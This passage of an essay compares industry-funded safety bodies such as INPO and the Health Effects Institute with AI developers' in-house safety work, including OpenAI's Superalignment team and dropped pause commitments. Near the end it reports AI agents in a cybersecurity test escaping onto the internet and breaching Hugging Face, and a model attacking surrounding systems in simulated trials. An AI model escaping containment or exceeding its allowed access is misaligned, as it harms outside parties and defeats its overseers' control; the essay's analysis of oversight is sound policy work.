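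AI also differs from tobacco in that much of its risk lies in the future. By 1953 epidemiologists could count smokers with lung cancer, whereas a future AI catastrophe has no victims to count yet. Deliberate concealment is therefore less likely, because there is no conclusive proof to hide, and developers may be as uncertain as anyone else. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that AI already causes, such as attacks on software or possible harm to young users, where a company may well hold data that outsiders lack.

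For future risks, though, who controls the research matters more because evidence is lacking. Patterson could eventually prove Kehoe wrong with a measurement, but if two experts disagree about whether a future model will evade human control, there may be no measurement to settle it in time, and the developer will probably decide what happens based on its own judgement.

Correcting the older industries also took a long time. About 40 years passed between the Frank Statement and the first large leaks of tobacco documents, and about 40 between the first deaths from leaded petrol and Patterson's paper. The sugar review took 49 years to come to light. Football was the fastest, but 15 years still passed between the founding of the committee and the league's admission. Zaremba thinks societies have only years to become resilient to AI. If he is right, even 15 years would be too long, and outsiders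 would need access before anything had visibly gone wrong.

The best objection to using these cases as precedents is that people remember them because they went wrong. Suppose 1,000 industry programmes have paid for safety research and 100 of them misled the public. If historians write about 40 of the misleading programmes and 10 of the other 900, 80% of the cases they cover will be misleading, although only 10% of all the programmes were. Bero makes the related point that tobacco and asbestos companies had to hand over internal letters when people sued them, which most industries have never had to do.

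Because of this objection, these cases can't show how often industry-funded safety research fails. The statistical studies in medicine are better for that, because they cover ordinary research as well as scandals. The objection also makes the two recurring failures a weaker explanation. Funders may well have chosen the questions and people in many programmes that did good work. If so, that kind of control is a risk factor but not a sufficient cause.

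The histories are still useful because they show that the methods of influence work in practice, and that respected scientists, published papers and public promises did not prevent them. Selection can also hide cases. Historians learned about the 1967 review because a few scientists' letters happened to survive in university libraries. Without them, the review would probably still pass for independent work, and nobody knows how many others do.

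## Industry-funded safety bodies that reduced harm

Industry-funded safety work has also had successes, one of which is older than the tobacco committee. Five American bodies, funded at least partly by the industries concerned or their insurers, have tested electrical goods and cars, inspected nuclear plants, studied air pollution and prepared for oil spills. In 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary donations with a compulsory levy. People cite these cases as models because they seem to have worked, so the selection is biased in the opposite direction from the scandals. The cases can still show what kept funders from controlling the findings.

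### Underwriters Laboratories

The World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago in 1893 had more electrical wiring than any real city of the time, much of it close to walls of plaster and jute. Fire insurers remembered the 1871 fire that destroyed much of Chicago and considered refusing to cover the fair. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, and issued the policies partly because of his inspections. In 1894 Merrill opened a testing laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, with backing from insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, records that the laboratory did 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000.

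The insurers had good reason to want accurate results. If Merrill passed a dangerous switch, they would pay for the fires, and if he failed a safe one, they might turn away good business.

In 1906 the laboratory introduced a label for products that met its standards. To earn it, a manufacturer submitted samples for testing, and inspectors then visited the factory to check that later batches were as good. In 1917 the laboratory separated its finances from the insurers' national board and came to depend on manufacturers' fees. Merrill wanted to be free of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda, and the insurers feared being drawn into lawsuits over the laboratory's work.

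This was an auditee-pays model, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but it doesn't seem to have made the laboratory lenient. Around the time of the change, only about half of the products submitted passed. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and the laboratory did not sell design advice to those whose products failed. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, had authority over its findings.

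The more important difference was probably who used the results. A factory in Gujarat needed only a report that kept the regulator away, so a false one was good enough, but a manufacturer of electrical goods needed a label that insurers trusted. If the laboratory had passed everything, insurers would have stopped trusting the label and manufacturers would have had less reason to pay for it.

There is little direct evidence of how much harm Underwriters Laboratories prevented. Its label output grew from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923, but this measures uptake, not harm prevented. The authorised history credits it with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths but gives no estimate. Zaremba's view that the laboratory was among the institutions that made electricity safe is plausible, but electrical codes and better engineering were reducing the danger at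 the same time, so nobody can say how large its share was.

The laboratory also overlooked a serious health hazard. Its first official test, in March 1894, was of an asbestos paper, which Merrill found fireproof but unreliable as an electrical insulator. Underwriters Laboratories and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, but it also caused deadly lung disease. Fire insurers paid for fires and not for lung disease, so even an honest laboratory that served them could miss the larger danger. An AI assessor whose clients worry mainly about software flaws could likewise miss other risks.

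### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, though no single disaster prompted them to. At first it mainly supported other groups' road-safety work. At the end of the 1960s William Haddon, a physician who had been the first head of the federal traffic safety agency, turned it into a research body that studied vehicles and roads as well as drivers. This moved attention from the user to the product, roughly the opposite of what the packaging companies did with litter.

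In 1995 the institute began rating cars by crashing them at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that covered 40% of the car's front. It rates each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and publishes the results. The institute buys most of its test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't withhold a model or supply a specially strengthened one. It can't ban a car, but buyers read the ratings and manufacturers advertise good ones.

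Many cars did badly in the institute's early tests, but nearly all now earn the top rating in the original frontal test. The institute estimates that a driver in a car rated good in that test is about 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor. For its side-impact test, introduced in 2003, the difference is about 70%. These figures are based on deaths on real roads, so they are better evidence than test scores, but they are the institute's own and show only an association. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the driver's age but couldn't adjust for everything, and careful drivers may prefer safer cars.

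Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 the institute added a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and carmakers strengthened their vehicles in response. The institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened the side they expected the institute to test. The institute then added a passenger-side test, which did not require the manufacturers' agreement.

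Insurers' interests also affected what the institute studied. It spent years testing how much bumpers cost to repair after slow collisions, which affects insurers' costs more than people's safety. This did little harm because insurers also pay when people are hurt, so they wanted good research on serious crashes too.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to stricter federal regulation. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

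The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO's inspections worked at the time. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent five to six weeks assessing each plant, including two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from utilities, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned, and the 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

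INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and did not publish the grades. Once a year its president read them out privately to the chief executives of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

Insurers played an unusually strong part in this. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage at the plants themselves, could see INPO's grades and charged less for well-rated plants. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. The nuclear engineer and blogger Devanney describes membership as voluntary only in theory, because it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

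The rest of INPO's power came from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because INPO could embarrass a plant's executives but only the NRC could close the plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

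### Why each utility was a hostage

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than 100 interviews to explain why competent utilities agreed to such intrusive inspections. Utilities had mostly kept to themselves before the Three Mile Island accident, which showed them that the public and politicians would judge the whole industry by its worst plant. A well-run utility could lose its investment because of a mistake at a company it didn't control. This made every operator a hostage to the others and gave the best ones a reason to find the worst and make them improve.

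To illustrate this incentive with invented figures, suppose one of the 26 utilities could spend $150 million to reduce its chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that utility $10 billion, and would cost each of the other 25 utilities $1 billion through stricter rules and lost public support. The improvement is worth $100 million to the utility itself (1% of $10 billion), so the utility would not pay for it. But it is worth $250 million to the others combined (1% of $25 billion), so they have good reason to put pressure on the utility, lend it staff or even help with the bill.

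American law tied the utilities more closely together by making them, in effect, insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage to the public exceeds one plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute.

Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", because it worked through shared standards and peer pressure. It depended on circumstances that are less common elsewhere. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing their methods to one another. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 spill, warned that a similar body for oil might struggle because companies could be reluctant to share confidential technical information. Offshore drilling also uses more varied technology than nuclear power does.

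### Whether INPO made reactors safer

The best statistical evidence comes from *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), which studied 47 reactors that were already running before 1976. It measured the risk of an unplanned outage, adjusting for how long each reactor had been running and how recently it had undergone major maintenance. Most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts heavy stress on equipment and makes a serious accident more likely.

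Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991 (95% confidence interval 44–54%). The reactors with the worst early records improved most, as one would expect if peers were concentrating on the weakest plants. Of the 47 reactors, 27 had statistically significant improvements over the whole period, and none became significantly worse.

But David and colleagues only compared reactors before and after the reforms, with no control group. The NRC also increased its inspections and demanded better control rooms and training during the same years, so David and colleagues could not separate its effect from INPO's. In their abstract, they credit efforts led by the NRC.

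Unplanned outages are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's undamaged reactor had the lowest estimated outage risk of the 47 reactors studied. The reactor that melted was too new to be included, but its neighbour's good record evidently didn't mean that it was safe.

Reactors also became more productive, running about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% in the late 2000s (Claims Journal, 2010). This is weaker evidence about safety, but it helps explain why utilities kept paying. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation can pay for itself.

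INPO's secrecy makes its work hard for outsiders to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times criticised it for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Supporters reply that managers speak more openly when their answers stay private. That is reasonable as long as someone with power sees the results, and here the insurer saw the grades and the NRC heard about serious problems.

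The arrangement is now under strain. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, according to Camacho. Many of these start-ups have never built a reactor and see INPO as more bureaucracy. The NRC also plans to cut its own inspections, which its chair has defended by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC cuts back because peer inspection works, it may remove some of the oversight that made peer inspection effective.

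### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies how pollution from vehicles affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency usually pays half of its budget, and makers and sellers of vehicles and engines pay the other half. An independent board governs it. One scientific committee oversees the research, and a separate one reviews the results.

The institute's hardest test concerned the Harvard Six Cities study. From the mid-1970s, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that death rates were 26% higher in the city with the most fine-particle pollution than in the city with the least, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A study of more than 500,000 people using American Cancer Society data found that death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in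 the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on these results when it set a new limit on fine particles in 1997.

Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and did not want to publish the data. Critics suggested that smoking or inactive lifestyles might explain the deaths, but they couldn't test this without the records. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent re-analysis. The EPA says that it, Congress and industry had also requested one.

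The institute appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team audited a sample of the original records, repeated the calculations and then tried many other statistical methods. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports nearly the same results as the original studies.

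| Study | Adults followed | Extra deaths in the most polluted city, original | Extra deaths in the most polluted city, re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 8,111 | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 17% | 18% |

The team also published results that helped the critics. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities or for another pollutant, sulphur dioxide. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team accounted for the fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The institute's reviewers added that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

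Both government and industry could accept this process for several reasons. Half of the institute's funding came from the EPA, which wanted support for its new limit, and half came from industry, where many companies wanted to weaken it. An advisory board that included interested parties helped choose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Krewski's team could examine the confidential records without making them public, which addressed the critics' complaint and kept Harvard's promise. Neither the EPA nor the companies reviewed the report before publication.

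Acceptance was probably also easier because the vehicle makers weren't the main losers. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* notes that the findings were costly for operators of fossil-fuel power plants, and these companies did not fund the institute. But opponents continued to call the confidential records "secret science", and in 2018 the EPA proposed limiting its use of studies whose data were not public.

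The institute has continued to publish findings inconvenient for industry. RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels* says that the institute's study of 68.5 million older Americans found higher death rates even where pollution was below the legal limit. The institute's effect on health is indirect, since it can only supply evidence and the EPA decides what to do with it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* reports that later studies supported the Six Cities findings, and that the stricter limits that followed save an estimated many thousands of lives a year. Most of the credit for that belongs to the original researchers and the regulators, but the institute made the researchers' evidence harder to dismiss.

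### The Marine Well Containment Company

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well until BP capped it on 15 July. Six days later Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell agreed to build a system that could contain a similar blowout. According to Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), each promised $250 million, for a total of $1 billion.

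Oil companies formed the nonprofit Marine Well Containment Company in December 2010, and an interim system was ready in February 2011. By the end of March 2011 the company had ten members, each with an equal share and an equal vote (Marine Well Containment Company, 2011). The full system was meant to collect up to 100,000 barrels of oil a day from a well 10,000 feet down. Non-members can pay to use it for a particular well.

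The members also had a commercial reason to pay. The federal government had suspended deepwater drilling, and Oilfield Technology's *Oil and gas consortium developing well blowout response measures* reported that the government would end the suspension early only if companies could show they could contain a blowout. ExxonMobil describes the system as a way both to protect the Gulf and to "allow new permits to be issued". The $250 million was probably a good investment for a company with valuable wells waiting to be drilled.

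This case has the weakest evidence of reduced harm. In a 2012 exercise, regulators had the company lower its main capping device to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water, which showed that the equipment could reach a well. But the system does not seem to have faced a real blowout, so it may not have prevented any harm yet.

*Changing Business as Usual* identified further weaknesses in the original system. Its designers had planned for another spill like Deepwater Horizon, but it could not have dealt with one like the 1979 Ixtoc spill, in which the rig collapsed on top of the well. Companies could also already drill deeper than the system's 10,000-foot limit. It was unclear who would pay to improve the equipment. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, oil companies had promised large sums for research through another nonprofit, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, but largely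 forgot the promise as the spill faded from memory.

Containment also does nothing to prevent a blowout. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, called the plan a "positive step" but wanted the companies to spend more on prevention too. A similar comment could be made about Daybreak and Glasswing, because they help contain a danger that more capable models keep increasing.

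### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, British gambling companies' licences required them to contribute to research, prevention or treatment of gambling-related harm, but each company chose how much to give. Many of these donations went to the charity GambleAware, which made grants. The campaign group Gambling with Lives, in *Statutory levy announced by the Government*, recalls that contributions were under £10 million a year when the group was founded. They later rose considerably.

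On 6 April 2025 the UK government replaced these donations with a compulsory levy. Its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gave two main reasons: many companies were not paying their fair share, and people believed that the industry had too much influence over where the money went. The government called this influence a perception and did not present proof of it, but argued that the belief alone had damaged trust in the research and the treatment services.

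Under the UK's statutory gambling levy, online casinos and bookmakers pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield (roughly what customers lose). High-street casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and other businesses pay between 0.1% and 0.2%. The government expected the levy to raise £90–100 million a year. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the government's *Statutory gambling levy*. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The National Health Service and other public bodies decide how to spend the money, and ministers promised that the industry would "have no say", as quoted in Harris Hagan's *White Paper Series*.

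It is too soon to tell whether the levy has reduced harm, and the first formal review is due by 2030. The levy also led GambleAware to announce that it would close by the end of March 2026, according to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware to cease operations due to new UK gambling levy*. The government, worried about gaps in treatment, asked companies to keep donating until the levy began. The levy still leaves a conflict of interest, because it raises more money when gamblers lose more, but a public body that depends on this money has no reason to please any particular company.

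Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April 2026. At the online rate of 1.1%, a company with that revenue would owe $330 million a year in cash, more than three times the list price of Glasswing's original credits.

### The five controls compared

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the questions and people | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who must act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
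| Underwriters Laboratories, after 1917 | Manufacturers, whether they pass or fail | The laboratory, with expert councils | Manufacturers that want the label | The laboratory | Manufacturers, if they want the label |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers | The institute | Mostly nobody; it buys the cars | The institute | Nobody; buyers can choose another car |
| INPO | Utilities, by number of reactors | INPO, under a board of utility executives | Utilities, under pressure from their insurer | INPO, which keeps the grades private | Utilities; the NRC can shut a plant |
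| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle and engine makers, half each | The institute's board and committees | Whoever holds the data | The institute, without funders' review | Nobody; the EPA may use the findings |
| Marine Well Containment Company | Oil companies | The member companies, with equal votes | The operator of the damaged well | Does not apply, since it supplies equipment | Operators must show they can contain a blowout |
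| British gambling levy | Gambling companies, at rates set by law | Public bodies | Mostly the companies, for their own data | The researchers | Nobody, under the levy itself |

No single arrangement explains the successes, but in each case the funders stood to lose from a comforting but false answer because of something outside their control. INPO and the containment company have boards drawn from the companies that fund them, which is the kind of control that went wrong in tobacco and football. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can't make anyone act on its findings.

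### What made accuracy pay

For three of the six bodies, that outside pressure came partly from insurers. Fire insurers relied on Merrill's tests, car insurers pay for the crash tests, and the nuclear insurer used INPO's grades to set premiums. These insurers all lost money if an inspector missed a danger. The Health Effects Institute instead had two funders who wanted different answers. The tobacco committee had no insurers with money at stake and no such split among its funders.

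Regulators were the other main source of pressure. INPO needed the NRC to close Peach Bottom, and oil companies built their containment system quickly because they needed drilling permits. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of self-policing without that pressure. In 2004 the US markets regulator let large investment banks assess many of their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme as a failure in 2008, after the banks had badly underestimated a fall in house prices. Electric utilities persuaded the federal government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Two cases are weak evidence, but together with Peach Bottom they suggest that self-policing works better alongside regulation than in place of it.

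Shared losses mattered in nuclear power and offshore drilling but not in car safety, where one manufacturer's bad rating helps its rivals. An industry-funded safety body can probably succeed in two ways. Public ratings let companies compete on safety, if customers care about the results. Private peer inspection works when companies don't gain from one another's failures, because they can then share embarrassing information. A body that kept its ratings secret in an industry of fierce rivals would have neither advantage.

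### Which conditions AI developers meet

Safety assessments of frontier developers do not yet have a funder with a strong financial interest in accurate findings. Insurers are the obvious candidates, but it is unclear how much AI risk they will cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If governments allow broad exclusions, insurers will lose nothing when an assessment is wrong and will have little reason to pay for a better one.

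AI developers partly meet the condition that a regulator backs the safety body. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a model, though it did so through a sudden order against one company. No American agency both inspects frontier developers regularly and can stop a model's release the way the NRC can shut down a reactor.

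It is harder to judge whether AI developers share losses. A serious AI disaster would probably bring stricter rules for every developer, as Three Mile Island did for every utility. The smaller incidents so far have been different. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google, so its rivals may well have gained. Developers also guard their methods far more closely than utilities did. A large enough accident might make developers depend on each other's safety, but a safety body is supposed to prevent accidents of that size.

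Competition over public ratings should improve AI models' reliability for customers much more than it reduces danger to everyone else. Car buyers care about crash tests because they will be in the car. A company that buys an AI model cares whether the model deletes its files, but is unlikely to be harmed itself if a stranger uses the same model to design a virus.

An outside group can do some of this work without the developer's approval by paying to use a public model, much as the highway institute buys a car. But the developer can change the model the next day or close the tester's account for breaking its terms, problems that crash testers mostly don't face. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith testing, which would help. For unreleased models and internal records, they find that developers can still substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it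 covers and whether anyone publishes it.

The closest AI equivalent to the Health Effects Institute is the AI Safety Fund, which also pools money from several companies. But its other donors are philanthropies, no government pays half its budget, and it has no scientific review committee comparable to the institute's. Governments and developers could set up a body closer to the institute without waiting for an accident or a new licensing system. If a developer reported that its safeguards had stopped nearly all attempts at misuse, a team that neither side had chosen could examine the private logs, repeat the analysis and publish the result. The developer would have to hand over the logs, as Harvard did with its records after intense pressure from Congress and industry.

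Staff for an AI version of INPO would also be scarce. INPO employed about 400 people in 2010 to inspect one kind of plant in one country. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people, a similar number, work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI. INPO could also borrow experienced operators from other utilities. An AI version could borrow engineers from rival developers, but it would first have to persuade those developers to let a competitor's staff inspect them.

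## Whether in-house safety programmes hold when they cost the company

Unless developers let in inspectors they don't control, most safety work on frontier models will stay inside the companies that sell them. This usually causes little conflict, because customers also want models that follow instructions and don't leak data. The lack of conflict is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety work used up computing power or time, or hurt its reputation. Cases where safety and commercial interests conflicted are more useful, but few are public, and nearly all of those concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

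### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Two senior researchers, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, led the team.

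*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to the promised 20%. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

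OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was so vague that the company could almost argue it had kept it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. On the last reading, a team that got 1% or 2% in its first year was on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before most of that compute would have been due.

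The pledge covered only a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would also have taken a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grew. If the total had tripled every year (an invented figure), the pledged share would have fallen from 20% to about 7% after one year and less than 1% after three. The pledge was a large commitment mainly at the start, when managers turned down the team's requests.

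Leike resigned that month, a few days after Sutskever left, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Several sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. If so, the programme depended on one executive's influence, and the public promise did little to protect it.

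OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They planned to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic to this than most commentators, but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

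A decent argument for the change is that safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can influence it sooner. But many of the researchers left. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more people had gone by late August 2024, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their shares in OpenAI. The company's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would fix it. Even an unenforced term could keep staff quiet, so outsiders may hear about only some of the conflicts inside a developer.

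### Other teams that OpenAI closed

In February 2026 OpenAI reportedly closed another group, its Mission Alignment team, and called this a routine reorganisation. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face a month earlier.

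A company can close a safety team without ending the team's work. It could reasonably decide that everyone who trains a model should be responsible for its safety. In the same week as the reports about the Preparedness team, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring its models more closely.

However, a separate team is easier for outsiders to follow. They can compare its budget with what the company promised, and its leader can resign and explain why. People learned about the missing compute because the Superalignment team had a public target and its own staff. If OpenAI now halved the time its researchers spend on catastrophic risks, outsiders would not see a team shrink.

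### Promises to pause

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew this commitment in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them.

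OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new policy, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

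Anthropic's argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A careful developer that stopped for two years would probably lose its lead to a less careful one, and the public might gain nothing. But a developer six months ahead of its rivals can stop for two months and still be four months ahead.

Anthropic also had rivals when it made the commitment in 2023, so it could have foreseen this problem. By 2026 its models were much more capable and far more money depended on releasing them. Anthropic may sincerely have concluded that the commitment was a mistake, but a company that cared only about revenue would also have dropped it.

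In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Both made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, including those in China, verifiably stopping at the same time. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither proposal specifies what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A joint pause would keep companies from losing ground to rivals, but if each waits for the others, none has to stop until someone negotiates an agreement.

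### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI slowed down on its own that summer after two events. In July, it learned that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. It then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, still unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

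The dates in the table come from OpenAI and from Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test, but its responders advised that there was no need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Patched a server that the agents had crashed, and resumed testing after three days |
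| 21 July | Disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Judged Astra safe enough to release, with some small experimental runs still on hold |
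| 3 September | Released Astra |

During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. The company used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the breach, OpenAI also paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting on 18 August. The company also deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

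OpenAI's delay is the best public example of a developer slowing down for safety, and it followed a rule the company had already written. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Fortune (2026) described this as a commitment to pause development until the safeguards were ready, and quoted OpenAI as saying that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

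The pause came at a difficult time for OpenAI's business. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion.

Still, the pause probably cost OpenAI much less than two weeks of revenue, about $1 billion at that rate, because the company paused only training and kept selling its products. If delaying a future model by two weeks cost OpenAI 10% of that revenue (a guess), the loss would be about $100 million. Altman said that the pause would affect more distant releases and that a new model was still coming soon.

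The new monitoring may cost more in the long run because it is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prevent another escape, so by August safety was largely in its own interest. This was less true in early July, when few people outside OpenAI knew that anything was wrong, and the company restarted its tests after three days. Its staff had not understood how serious the problem was, which partly excuses them. But the comparison suggests that public exposure contributed at least as much as the written rule to the longer pause.

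Some commenters quoted by Yicai suspected that developers could use safety pauses as an excuse when training runs were going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a pause from a genuine one. In this case the breach was real and Hugging Face had reported it to the police, so OpenAI had little need to invent a reason for pausing.

The end of the pause is harder to assess than its beginning, because OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some evidence on whether they were. In a simulated version of the test that led to the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

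These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them in its own tests. OpenAI had planned to set out safeguards for Critical models before it built one. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so it was choosing the safeguards while it decided whether Astra had met them. Outside testing does not always solve this problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5.

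### The safety committee and the trust

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the company's managers disagree. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. They also required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety matters.

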